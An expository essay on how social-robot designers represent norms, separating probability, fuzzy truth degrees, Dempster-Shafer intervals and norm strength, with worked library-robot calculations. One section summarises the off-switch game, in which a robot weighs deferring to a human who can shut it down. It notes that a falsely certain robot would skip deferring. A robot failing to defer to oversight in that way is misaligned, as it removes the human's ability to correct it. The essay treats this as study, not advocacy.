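# Norm strength and uncertainty about norms in robot representations

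## What a number attached to a norm can mean

Social norms are mostly unwritten rules for sharing a place or a task, such as waiting your turn at the counter, knocking before you go in, or keeping your voice down in a library. Engineers who build robots for homes, hospitals and public buildings want the robots to follow these norms too, so they need a way to store them. A stored norm has at least an action, a setting and a verdict (talking, in the library, forbidden). Some designers add a number between 0 and 1 to express doubt or degree, which a verdict alone can't do. But that number can measure several different things. A 0.5 beside the rule against talking could mean that the robot has no information about whether the rule exists, that half of the library's readers reject it, or that everyone accepts it but nobody minds much when a visitor breaks it.

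### Norms and deontic status

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, some action in some context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and demand that each other follow it. The second condition distinguishes norms from widespread preferences. Putting milk in coffee is only a preference, however many people do it, because nobody requires it of other customers, whereas queueing to order the coffee is a norm because customers expect it of one another. The definition doesn't require punishment, so a community that has never sanctioned anybody can still have the norm.

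Malle and colleagues call the first condition prevalence and the second normative demand. The two usually rise together, and as a first approximation Malle and colleagues are willing to treat demand as a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such as the severity of a violation's consequences. But they hold that neither reduces to the other. When a community's norms change, demand sometimes stays strong while compliance falls. And when a rule obviously benefits those who follow it, nearly everyone may comply even though hardly anyone demands it.

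A norm also gives the action a deontic status, that is, a status concerning duty. The action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. In a library, checking out a book before leaving with it is obligatory, and shouting in the reading room is forbidden. "Permitted" here means optional, like sitting by the window, though logicians often count obligatory actions as permitted too. Permission fits the two conditions only loosely, since nobody demands that a person make use of it. It is easiest to read a permitted action as one on which the community makes no demand either way.

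### Five quantities in one library

In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle imagine a person who enters a library for the first time. Some patrons whisper, others talk loudly, and a sign on the wall prohibits talking. One observer might conclude that the library forbids talking, while another, who saw a group chatting at the checkout counter, might conclude that it permits talking. A robot in the visitor's place could record at least five different things about the rule.

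The robot may be unsure whether the community has the rule at all, which is existence doubt. The sign could be left over from a stricter librarian, and the readers could be silent only because they are reading. The rule either exists or does not, and the uncertainty is entirely in the robot's knowledge.

The robot may instead be sure of the rule but unsure whether it applies in the present situation, such as at a checkout desk or in a conference room. This application doubt deserves attention because norms are so local. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the answers belonged to only one scene. A robot that mistakes its setting will therefore usually apply the wrong rules. Malle and colleagues also doubt that an agent must find every item on a long checklist to recognize a context. They find it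 more plausible that the agent adds up the features it notices into an overall likelihood of being in that context. That likelihood is a natural choice for the number that represents application doubt.

Agreement is the share of the community that endorses the rule. It is a fact about the patrons, independent of any robot. It is close to prevalence but can differ from it, because a patron can comply with a rule she thinks silly, or endorse the rule and still take a phone call. Agreement varies a good deal among real norms. In preliminary work by Malle's group, the eight rules that people named most often for everyday scenes had rates from 94% to 21%. Those rates come from what people thought to mention, so the lower ones probably understate agreement, since a person may endorse a rule without mentioning it.

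Norm strength is how strongly a community demands compliance. English has phrases for different strengths, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" for prohibitions and from "suggested" to "required" for prescriptions, and speakers largely agree on their order. Two libraries can both have a norm against talking, but the norm is stronger in the one that throws visitors out for it than in the one where it only draws a disapproving look.

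The last quantity, the degree of fit, is how far a situation meets a vague condition when all the facts are known. It arises from the words people use to state the rule, such as "talking". A lecture delivered across a reading table clearly counts as talking and breathing clearly does not, but a murmur to a neighbour falls somewhere between. Even if the robot has measured the murmur's volume exactly, it may still find that the murmur is only partly a case of talking.

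The table gives each of the five the value 0.5. For the two kinds of doubt, this value is the probability the robot assigns to the norm existing or to the norm applying.

| Quantity | What 0.5 means in the library | What would change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Existence doubt | The robot gives even odds that this library has a rule against talking. | A word with the librarian |
| Application doubt | The rule certainly exists, and the robot gives even odds that it covers the checkout desk. | Finding out where the quiet area ends |
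| Agreement | Half of the patrons endorse the rule and half do not. | Patrons changing their minds |
| Norm strength | The patrons want quiet with middling force, halfway between making no demand and an absolute ban. | The community becoming stricter or laxer |
| Degree of fit | The murmur that the robot hears is halfway to being talk. | The speaker raising or lowering her voice |

A robot must keep the five meanings apart because they call for different conduct. It can resolve uncertainty by asking or looking, but learning more does not change a weak norm, public disagreement or a borderline case such as a murmur. Once two of these meanings share a single stored number, no later calculation can recover which one produced it.

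Even a number that measures strength needs a stated scale. The fourth row assumes a scale for prohibitions alone, on which 0 means no demand and 1 an absolute ban. Malle and colleagues propose a single scale for all three statuses, with 0 for prohibited, 0.5 for permitted and 1 for prescribed. On that scale, the same moderate rule against talking would be near 0.25, if the scale is evenly spaced, and 0.5 would mean that talking is optional. They also report a proposal to add prevalence to this scheme as a confidence interval around the estimated demand, so that low prevalence appears as uncertainty about the demand. This is compact, but the width of the interval would then reflect both disagreement among people and lack of data. A library where a complete survey shows that patrons are evenly split could get the same wide interval as a library where the robot has questioned three people, although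 more questions would help only in the second.

Researchers have used three main tools for putting such quantities into figures, and each was built for a particular kind of quantity.

### Probability

Here, a probability is a degree of belief in a statement that is either true or false, so it suits doubt about whether a norm exists well. The robot starts with a prior, the probability it assigns before it looks, and revises it according to how well each hypothesis predicts what it then sees. The revised probability is the posterior.

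Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that this library has a norm against talking. It listens for ten minutes and hears nobody. If the chance of such a silence is 0.8 in a library with the norm and 0.2 in one without it, the posterior probability of the norm is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Then two students hold a loud conversation and no one looks up. This might have probability 0.1 if the norm exists and 0.4 if it does not. The new products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the posterior is 0.5 again.

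The calculation is correct, and it returns the robot to its starting probability of 0.5. That figure doesn't show that the robot has now heard evidence on both sides, where before it had none. The calculation also doesn't measure how strongly the patrons would object to talking. If the posterior had risen to 0.99, the robot would be almost certain that a norm exists, but breaking it might still draw only a raised eyebrow.

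### Fuzzy degrees

Fuzzy logic allows statements to be more or less true. A robot in a care home has a rule not to show visitors in until the resident is dressed. If it sees him in trousers and socks, with his shirt over the chair, "the resident is dressed" is about half true, and the robot stores a fuzzy degree of 0.5. If the door is shut and he is equally likely to be fully dressed or still in his nightclothes, the robot also stores 0.5, but as a probability. Opening the door would change the probability to 0 or 1, whereas looking longer at the half-dressed resident would not change the fuzzy degree, because the robot already has the relevant facts.

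Didier Dubois and Henri Prade have repeatedly argued for this distinction. In *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013), they consider the statement "Mary is young" when Mary is known to be 30, a borderline age. They hold that the degree attached to the statement is a grade of its truth and expresses no uncertainty about whether it is true. Uncertainty arises when we are told only that Mary is young and have to guess her age. Their formula for that case uses truth degrees as weights in calculating beliefs, though the degrees are not beliefs themselves. Suppose that Mary is 20, 30 or 40, each with prior probability one third, and that "young" fits these ages to degrees 1, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying each prior by its degree and rescaling gives probabilities of two thirds for 20, one third for 30 and zero for 40.

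In one interpretation that Dubois and Prade offer, a degree of fit such as 0.5 is the proportion of people for whom the word covers the case. If fifty of a hundred library patrons say that a certain murmur counts as talking, its degree of fit is 0.5. That share reflects agreement about whether the word applies, and all hundred patrons may still agree that the library should forbid talking.

The two kinds of number differ most sharply in how they combine. In the usual fuzzy logics, a fixed rule gives the degree of a compound statement from the degrees of its parts. For example, "and" commonly takes the smaller degree and "or" the larger. Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013), in *Fuzzy logic and probability*, point out that probabilities allow no such rule. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.5 to "this library forbids talking" and 0.5 to "this library forbids phone calls". The probability of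 both is 0.5 if the two bans always go together, 0.25 if they are independent, and 0 if no library ever has both. The inputs are the same in all three cases, so no rule that uses only those inputs can get all three answers right.

A simpler case shows that no fixed rule can calculate the probability of an "or" statement from the probabilities of its two parts. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.5 to "the library forbids talking", and therefore 0.5 to its negation. Its belief in "the library forbids talking or it does not" has to be 1, but its belief in "the library forbids talking or the library forbids talking" has to be 0.5, since the second half adds nothing. Both statements join two parts that each have probability 0.5, so a fixed rule would have to return both 1 and 0.5 from the same inputs. For the half-dressed man, by contrast, "he is dressed or he is not" can reasonably be half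 true.

Dubois and Prade (2001), in *Possibility Theory, Probability Theory and Multiple-Valued Logics*, trace a long dispute in artificial intelligence to the "unfortunate confusion" of degrees of truth with degrees of belief. They claim to show that any scheme that always combines degrees of belief by fixed rules can express very little at best, and at worst reduces to plain true and false, with no room for doubt. Degrees of partial truth, which belong to vague statements, can follow such rules. In 1993 Elkan had claimed a result that would make fuzzy logic trivial. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, answered that the claim relied on too strong a notion of equivalence and was tied to treating uncertainty by fixed rules, which they showed to be impossible. Dubois (2011), in *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States*,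 finds the same confusion in older logics that treat "unknown" as a third truth value, ½, halfway between false and true. Robot designers can easily make the same mistake by storing 0.5 for "no information" in a field that the rest of the program treats as "half true".

A sentence can also be both vague and uncertain. *An Introduction to Fuzzy & Annotated Semantic Web Languages* (2018) gives the example "there will be heavy rain tomorrow", which is uncertain because nobody knows tomorrow's weather and vague because heavy rain has no exact threshold. The expected truth combines the two by averaging the degree of truth over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If the resident will be fully dressed at ten o'clock with probability 0.5 and half dressed with probability 0.5, the expected truth of "he will be dressed" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The score is the same if he is certain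 to be three-quarters dressed at ten. The average may be good enough for ranking options, but a robot that keeps only the average can't distinguish these cases, so it can't tell whether knocking to find out would be worthwhile.

Probabilities are even easier to confuse with truth degrees because the probability of one sentence can legitimately become the truth degree of another. Hájek and colleagues build a logic on this observation. "The library forbids talking" is either true or false and has, say, probability 0.7. "It is probable that the library forbids talking" is vague because "probable" has no sharp boundary, and its degree of truth can be set at 0.7. The number is the same for both sentences, so only a careful label shows which one it describes.

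### Dempster-Shafer intervals

The third tool, Dempster-Shafer theory (also called evidence theory), replaces the single number with two, belief and plausibility, to separate no evidence from balanced evidence, which both came out at 0.5 in the silent reading room example. It starts from a list of mutually exclusive possibilities, here "forbids talking" and "does not forbid talking". The robot distributes a total weight of 1, called the mass, over them, and it may assign some of the mass to the whole set, leaving that part uncommitted. The belief in a claim is the total mass that supports it outright. The plausibility is the total mass that does not contradict it, which equals 1 minus the belief in the opposite claim.

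An example that Dubois uses for testimony can be applied to the library. A patron tells the robot that the library forbids talking. The robot estimates a 0.3 chance that the patron doesn't know the rule and made the answer up, and a 0.1 chance that he is lying if he does know. The patron knows and tells the truth with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, which puts mass 0.63 on "forbids". He knows and lies with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, which puts 0.07 on "does not forbid". The remaining 0.30 goes to the set containing both possibilities, because an invented answer carries no information about the rule. Belief in the rule is therefore 0.63 and plausibility is 0.63 + 0.30 = 0.93, so the robot stores the interval [0.63, 0.93]. A robot that could store only one probability would have to divide the uncommitted 0.30 between the two possibilities. An even split would give 0.78, which doesn't record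 the 0.3 chance that the patron made the answer up.

Dubois and Prade compare a coin about which a person knows nothing with a coin that has come up heads in half of 1,000,000 tosses. The person should be equally uncertain about the next toss of either coin, but knows far more about the second. Dempster-Shafer intervals can represent this difference. The tested coin has the interval [0.5, 0.5] for heads, because half of the mass supports heads, half supports tails, and none is uncommitted. The unknown coin has [0, 1], because no mass supports either heads or tails. The width of the interval measures ignorance. An interval of [0.3, 0.7] lies between these extremes, with equal support for heads and tails and an ignorance of 0.4.

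Dubois and Prade add that more evidence can be expected to reduce ignorance, while randomness that has shown itself over many trials is hard to remove. This distinction needs some care when applied to norms. If a robot knew that exactly half of all libraries forbid talking, it might store [0.5, 0.5] for the one it has just entered. But the rule in this library is already settled, and the robot can ask the librarian what it is, so it still has reason to ask even though the interval is narrow.

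Defenders of plain probability reply that a statistician can distinguish the two coins by spreading probability over each coin's possible biases, evenly for the unknown coin and in a tight peak around one half for the tested one. The failure therefore lies more in using a single figure than in probability itself. Dubois and Prade raise a different problem about where the figures come from when there is no evidence. Suppose we assign 0.5 to every claim we know nothing about, including the claims that horse number 4 will win a race and that an even-numbered horse will win it. The first claim implies the second, so the chance that some other even-numbered horse wins is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is an absurd conclusion to draw from knowing nothing. Likewise, if "the library forbids all speech" and "the library forbids loud speech" each get 0.5, the probability that the library bans only loud speech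 is zero.

The standard reply is to list the exclusive alternatives first (all speech banned, only loud speech banned, neither) and spread the probability over them. This works well enough for a robot with a short, fixed catalogue of norms. Dubois and Prade have in mind systems that keep running into cases nobody listed, and for those systems the option of leaving mass uncommitted is an advantage.

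The interval also gives a modest reading of hedged speech. Dubois and Prade treat "Mary is probably young" as setting a lower bound on a probability. By the same method, if a regular visitor says that the library probably forbids talking, and the robot takes "probably" to mean at least 0.8, it puts mass 0.8 on "forbids". It leaves the other 0.2 uncommitted because the speaker offered nothing in favour of the opposite claim, so the interval is [0.8, 1].

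What an interval means still depends on the claim it is attached to. An interval of [0.8, 1] for "this library forbids talking" describes the evidence for that claim, not how much the patrons care about the rule. To represent strength as well, the designer has to define separate possibilities for different strengths, such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden outright". With mass 0.6 on the first, 0.1 on the second and 0.3 uncommitted between them, the robot assigns [0.6, 0.9] to a weak norm and [0.1, 0.4] to a strict one. The claims then describe the norm's strength, and the intervals express uncertainty about which claim is true.

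## How the confusion changes what a robot does

A delivery robot in a library can save time by cutting through the reading room. Suppose its designer measures the benefit of the shortcut and the harm of breaking a norm in the same unit, and the shortcut has a benefit of 3. In one library, the robot knows for certain that readers object to machines in the room, but they object only mildly, so the harm of breaking this norm (norm A) is 2. In another library, the robot has heard a rumour that the manuscripts department bans machines from the room. It gives this ban (norm B) a probability of 0.2, but if the ban exists, it is strict, and the harm of breaking it is 10.

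The cost represents norm strength, and the probability represents doubt that the norm exists. Malle and colleagues treat stronger norms as costlier to violate, and they want an agent facing conflicting norms to keep its violation costs as low as possible. The expected cost of crossing the room is probability times cost, which is 1 × 2 = 2 under norm A and 0.2 × 10 = 2 under norm B. One crossing is therefore worth 3 − 2 = 1 on average in either library. If the designer divides the expected cost by 10, the highest cost on the scale, the robot stores 0.2 for both norms.

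### Asking first, and crossing every day

Suppose the robot can also ask the librarian, who knows the rules, but the delay reduces its reward by 0.5. Under norm A, the robot already knows the answer, and the shortcut is worth more than the readers' annoyance, so it crosses whatever the librarian says and ends with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Under norm B, its choice depends on the answer. With probability 0.8 there is no ban, and the robot crosses and gains 3. With probability 0.2 there is a ban, and it takes the long way round and gains 0. The average is 2.4, or 1.9 after subtracting 0.5 for the delay. Asking therefore halves the value of the shortcut under norm A and nearly doubles it under norm B.

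The difference between the two norms grows with repetition. Suppose the robot crosses the room every day for ten days, and nobody ever comments. Under norm A it collects 1 a day and ends at +10. Under norm B it ends at +30 if the ban is only a rumour and at −70 if the ban is real. The average under norm B is still the same as under norm A, 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, but the robot now has a 20% chance of ending at −70. Gains and losses don't average out over the ten days, because the ban is either real on all of them or on none.

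Application doubt would give different results, even with the same 0.2. Suppose the ban certainly exists but holds only when the manuscripts are out, which happens on one day in five, at random and without any sign that the robot can see. Ten crossings are again worth +10 on average. But the robot would reach −70 only if the manuscripts were out at all ten crossings, which has a probability of about one in ten million. Its chance of ending below zero is about 12%.

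Information is also worth more over ten days. Under norm B, a robot that asks once, on the first morning, can expect a total of 0.8 × 30 − 0.5 = 23.5. If somebody always complains about a real violation, a robot that crosses without asking and stops at the first complaint can expect 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 7 = 22.6. Either policy is worth more than twice as much as ten silent crossings. Under norm A, asking on the first morning only lowers the total, to 9.5.

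### Why a fixed cut-off fails

A designer might avoid these calculations by having the robot obey only norms to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.9, a cut-off that at least one published system uses. The robot then obeys norm A, which is certain but trivial, and so forgoes a net gain of 1 each day. It ignores norm B, which is doubtful but serious.

Ignoring norm B does no harm on average for a single crossing at a probability of 0.2. As evidence for the ban builds up, the robot should stop crossing once the probability passes 0.3, because crossing has a positive expected value only while 10 times the probability is below 3. With a cut-off of 0.9 it keeps crossing, and at a probability of 0.85 each crossing loses 5.5 on average. For norm A the break-even point is 3 / 2 = 1.5, which no probability can reach, so crossing is right even when the norm is certain. The correct cut-off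 is the benefit of the act divided by the cost of the violation, so a cut-off of 0.9 suits an act worth 3 only if violating the norm costs about 3.3.

When the robot can also ask, it needs two cut-offs instead of one. Under norm B, asking avoids a loss of 7 whenever the robot would have crossed despite a real ban, so asking is better than crossing when 7 times the probability of a real ban exceeds the 0.5 lost by asking, which happens above about 0.07. Asking also recovers a gain of 3 whenever the robot would have stayed out for no reason, so it is better than staying out when the probability is below about 0.83. The robot should cross below 0.07, ask between 0.07 and 0.83, and stay out above 0.83. Calculating these limits requires separate figures for the loss and the probability.

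### What happens when someone confirms the rule

So far the robot has used its numbers without changing them. Suppose it stores only "0.2" beside the rule against entering the reading room, and its program treats the number as a probability. A passer-by sees it hesitate and says, "Yes, that is the rule." People say this nine times as often where such a rule exists as where it does not, so the remark has a likelihood ratio of 9. The robot converts 0.2 into odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, multiplies by 9 to get 2.25, and converts back to a probability of 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.69.

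This update is correct if the 0.2 came from norm B. The expected cost of crossing rises from 2 to 6.9, so the robot should stay out or, since 0.69 lies between the two limits, check with the librarian. If the 0.2 came from norm A, the update is wrong, because the robot already knew that readers object and the passer-by did not say how strongly. The cost of crossing is still 2, but the robot now calculates 6.9 and gives up a shortcut worth taking. Further confirmations increase the error, as the table shows for passers-by who answer independently of one another.

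| Passers-by who confirm the rule | Stored number | Expected cost the robot calculates, correct for norm B | Correct cost for norm A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 2.0 | 2 |
| One | 0.69 | 6.9 | 2 |
| Two | 0.95 | 9.5 | 2 |
| Three | 0.99 | 9.9 | 2 |

After three polite remarks about a minor courtesy, the robot treats it almost like an absolute ban. More people will confirm a trivial rule the better known it is, so the error is largest for widely known rules that people care little about.

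A program that reads the stored number as strength makes the opposite mistake. It treats the rumoured ban as a certain but trivial rule. Because it has no doubt about the rule, it never asks the librarian. When the passer-by confirms the rule, it leaves the 0.2 unchanged, because hearing that a rule exists is no evidence that the rule is strict. It keeps crossing the room for an apparent gain of 1 a day, although the expected value, given the evidence it has heard, is 3 − 6.9 = −3.9.

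The two programs also differ in how they use evidence. If a reader shouts at the robot, it becomes more likely that a rule exists and, if one does, that it is strict. The program with two numbers can revise each by the appropriate amount, but the program with one number has to treat the shout as evidence only about whether the rule exists or only about how strong it is. Learning both from the same behaviour is harder than updating either one alone, because a rule's existence and its strength can explain the same reaction.

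### When a single number is enough

A robot sometimes needs only a single number, as Ramachandran and Amir (2007) prove in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the rewards an expert is pursuing by watching the expert act. Because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, Ramachandran and Amir keep a probability distribution over all of them. They look for the policy (a rule for choosing an action in every situation) that on average falls least short of the best policy for the true rewards. They show that this is the policy that would be best if the rewards were known to equal their averages.

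The proof relies on the fact that a fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights reflect how often and how soon the policy leads to each situation. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so only the mean of the reward distribution matters. For the library robot, crossing under norm B has a reward of 3 with probability 0.8 and −7 with probability 0.2. The robot can replace this with a reward of 1 and lose nothing, provided that it cannot ask or learn and is risk-neutral, which means that it values a gamble averaging +10 as much as a sure +10. Under those conditions, norms A and B are equivalent.

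However, the number has to be the mean, and a designer could easily choose another summary. Ramachandran and Amir note that the best single estimate is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error. Another common choice is the most probable value. For norm B the mean cost is 2, but the median and the most probable cost are both 0, so a robot that stores either of those ignores the ban. Ramachandran and Amir warn that the most probable value is a poor summary of a distribution with several peaks. The cost distribution for a doubtful but strict norm always has two peaks, one at zero and one at the norm's full cost.

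Another kind of planner also needs only one number per norm. Its designer assigns no penalties to violations and wants the plan most likely to break no real norm. If the norms exist independently of one another, a plan's chance of breaking no real norm is the product of (1 − p) over every norm it would break if that norm existed, where p is the probability that it does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each norm gets a weight of −ln(1 − p), and the best plan is the one with the smallest total weight.

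For example, a norm with probability 0.4 has weight 0.51, and a norm with probability 0.7 has weight 1.20. If the robot has to break either two norms of the first kind or one of the second, it breaks the two, because their total weight is 1.02. The chance that neither of the two is real is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while the chance that the single norm isn't real is 0.3. A robot that minimised the average number of real norms broken would break the single norm instead, since the average is 0.7 for that choice and 0.8 for the other.

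The conversion is well known in general form. The 2015 paper *Exact and approximate inference in graphical models* describes how the same logarithm turns any probabilistic graphical model (one that builds a joint probability by multiplying local factors) into a weighted constraint network, in which local penalties add up, and how the conversion can be reversed. The solution with the lowest total penalty in the network is the most probable solution in the probabilistic model. This is convenient for a robot designer, because unmodified software written to trade off important norms against unimportant ones can also handle doubtful norms.

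It also makes it very easy to mix the two kinds of weight. Norm B at probability 0.2 has a weight of 0.22. Norm A is certain, so its weight is infinite, and a planner of this type would take almost any detour to avoid mildly annoying the readers. Suppose the designer tries to fix this by entering norm A's cost, 2, as its weight instead. The list now contains one weight that measures harm and another that measures doubt. If the planner must break either norm A or eight separate norms like B, it adds up 8 × 0.22 = 1.8, which is less than 2, and breaks the eight. The chance that at least one of them is real is 83%, and the expected cost is 16 instead of 2. Weights derived from doubt can be added together, and so can weights derived from strength, but a sum that contains both has no meaning.

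### The value of leaving the decision to someone else

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that the case for the mean reward fails once the robot can learn more. They study a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what a proposed act is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the act and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch. If she always allows acts that are good for her and stops the rest, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad.

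Their theorem also gives the size of the advantage, which is the smaller of two amounts: the probability that the act is good times the average gain if it is, and the probability that it is bad times the average loss if it is. Under norm B these are 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so waiting is worth 1.4 before the penalty for the delay. Subtracting that penalty of 0.5 leaves 0.9, the difference between asking first (1.9) and crossing at once (1). Under norm A the act is certainly worth 1, so waiting adds nothing. The advantage depends on the spread of the possible values around the mean, which the product 0.2 leaves out.

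The robot gains less from deferring when the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she allows an act of value U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone she is, so she errs most often when little is at stake. With β = 1, waiting under norm B is still worth 1.3. With β = 5 it is worth about 0.3, less than the robot loses through the delay, and with β = 10 the robot does slightly better by crossing without waiting. Under norm A, deferring is worse than crossing even with β = 1, because the robot knows that the crossing is worthwhile and the human refuses it 27% of the time. In general, a robot that is certain of the value of its act gains nothing from deferring and loses something whenever the human might err. A robot that mistakes uncertainty about norm B for weakness in the norm is certain in this sense, so it will not defer when it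 should.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief about the act's value and any pattern of human error. In that analysis, the robot's best choice depends on five statistics, so an average is far from enough even in a game with three options and one human.

### Planning when the rules themselves are uncertain

The off-switch game involves a single act, but robots usually have to carry out a sequence of steps under several possible rules, some of which concern order. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) uses the example of a robot that learns to set a table. If its teacher always puts down the dishes before the cutlery, this could be a social convention or a coincidence. The robot therefore holds several complete specifications of the task, written in a logic that can express "never", "eventually" and "not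 until", and assigns each a probability of being correct.

A plan may satisfy some of these specifications and violate others. Shah and colleagues define four ways of scoring it:

- The most likely rule considers only the most probable specification.
- Maximum coverage counts how many specifications the plan satisfies and ignores their probabilities.
- Minimum regret adds the probability of each specification that the plan satisfies and subtracts the probability of each that it violates.
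- The chance-constrained rule does the same sum, but first drops the least probable specifications, up to a total probability that the designer chooses.

The choice between maximum coverage and minimum regret can reverse the robot's behaviour. In one example, two specifications with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15 are compatible with each other but not with a third, which has probability 0.8. Maximum coverage satisfies the two improbable specifications because it satisfies as many as possible, while minimum regret satisfies the third.

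They tested the rules on a robot arm that sets a table with eight pieces and must place the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. From 30 demonstrations, they inferred 25 candidate specifications, of which the true one was the fourth most probable. For each rule below, they ran 20 trials on the arm and 20,000 in simulation.

| Scoring rule | Specifications considered | Violations on the arm | Violations in simulation | Different orders in simulation |
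|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance-constrained, dropping up to 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance-constrained, dropping up to 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The robot that acted on its best guess broke the true ordering in about half of the simulated trials, because the most probable specification lacked one of the ordering constraints. Hedging against all 25 specifications nearly eliminated the violations, but it reduced variety and made the planning problem much larger. This is good evidence that a robot should take its uncertainty into account instead of acting only on its best guess. However, compliance was easy in this task, since an order that satisfied every plausible rule was nearly always available and took no longer.

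The severity of a violation matters when compliance is burdensome, but none of the four rules includes it. A satisfied specification scores +1 and a violated one −1, whatever harm the violation would do. Suppose a specification requiring the library robot to take the shortcut has probability 0.8, and one forbidding it has probability 0.2. Minimum regret scores crossing at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, whether the ban protects a quiet corner or an irreplaceable manuscript. The robot crosses until the probability of the ban reaches 0.5, although the break-even point calculated earlier was 0.3. A designer could fix this by multiplying each term by a weight for how bad it would be to violate that specification.

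The probabilities can also come from two sources. Shah and colleagues mention beliefs that a robot infers from demonstrations, which reflect doubt, and sets of specifications that different experts supply, which may reflect disagreement. They recommend minimum regret for the demonstrations and maximum coverage for the experts, so the designer has to know where the probabilities came from before choosing a rule. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a later paper on the same planning method, keeps the belief over specifications and the same four rules.

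Malle and colleagues describe a planner by Kasenberg and Scheutz that represents the strength of norms but not uncertainty about them. It also uses norms written in a temporal logic, but it penalizes a violation more when the norm is stronger or the violation lasts longer. This lets it distinguish mild disapproval from a ban. To choose correctly between norm A and norm B, the library robot needs to make that distinction and also, like the table-setting robot, distinguish likely rules from unlikely ones.

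### Small probabilities of enormous wrongs

Multiplying probability by severity has critics, mostly among philosophers who write about moral uncertainty, the question of how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is true. One prominent proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. A person rates how good each option would be according to each theory, weights the ratings by her confidence in the theories, and chooses the option with the highest total. The calculation 0.2 × 10 for norm B similarly weights severity by probability.

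The best-known objection to this rule is that it is fanatical. A theory that an agent thinks almost certainly false can dictate what she does if it makes the stakes large enough. Suppose the library robot believes with probability 0.001 that a norm C exists, and the penalty for breaking C would be 10,000. The expected penalty is 10, so the robot gives up a shortcut worth 3 because of a norm that almost certainly does not exist. Anyone could therefore keep the robot out of the room by spreading a rumour of a norm with a large enough penalty, provided the robot gave the rumour even slight credence.

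One remedy is to cap the cost. A strength scale that ends at 10 limits the expected cost of norm C to 0.01, but it also prevents the robot from registering that some violations are a thousand times worse than others. Another remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, which brings back a fixed cut-off at an arbitrary point. In the library, asking is a better remedy. The robot would stay out without asking, so a question recovers a gain of 3 with probability 0.999 and is worth almost 3. A norm that certainly applies and has a cost of 10 has the same expected cost as norm C, but a question about it is worth nothing. The robot can therefore choose to ask about norm C only if it has kept probability and cost separate. If nobody can answer, the objection still applies.

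Another difficulty is that moral theories may not measure wrongness in a common unit. Community norms have a similar problem, because the agreed order of phrases for norm strength doesn't show how much stronger one norm is than another. The claim that breaking norm B is five times as bad as breaking norm A therefore needs separate evidence.

### What the robot tells people when it refuses

A robot also has to explain its reasons. If somebody asks it to carry a parcel through the reading room, it should reply "I am not sure this is allowed" under norm B and "this is slightly rude" under norm A. A person can settle the doubt by pointing to a notice or fetching the librarian, but the rudeness calls for an explanation of why the errand justifies it, or an apology to the readers.

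There is fairly good evidence that strength matters in a refusal. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, showed 58 people videos of a robot teaching two students a board game. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either for a hint about how to win or to look for money in the absent student's wallet. The robot either politely asked whether the student was sure they should be requesting this, or rebuked the student, calling the request wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

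The participants found the rebuke far too harsh for the student who wanted a hint and about right for the wallet. The robot became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked the student. There was weaker evidence that the polite question was too gentle for the wallet, and the question did not make the robot less likeable. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a designer who is unsure should err towards gentleness. *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) also starts from the expectation that a robot's response will be in proportion to the violation.

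The robot that mistook norm A's strength for a probability holds 0.99 for a minor courtesy after three confirmations. If it uses that number to choose its tone, it will rebuke people for something trivial, which is what made the robot in the videos unpopular. A robot with the reverse confusion would treat a 0.2 that expressed doubt about a norm as a measure of the norm's strength. It would then call entry to the manuscript room "slightly rude", and a visitor might reasonably conclude that little was at stake.

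Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, tested refusals that state how wrong the requested act is. In their videos, a person asks a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto someone who is asleep. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The robot could refuse without a reason, give a moral reason by calling the act "kind of wrong", "wrong" or "really wrong" depending on the contents, state the percentage chance that it would fail at the movement, or give both reasons. The 97 participants each judged three requests, for a total of 291 choices. They chose the moral reason alone 132 times, both reasons 126 times, the refusal without a reason 20 times and the chance of failure alone 13 times.

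These preferences hardly changed with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the movement, probably because participants thought all the requests were wrong, even the one with the empty cup, which they rated 4.7 out of 7 on average. Hanson and colleagues call for tests with milder violations and less widely accepted norms. The percentages in their videos concern what the robot can do, so the result does not show how people would react to a percentage about whether a rule exists.

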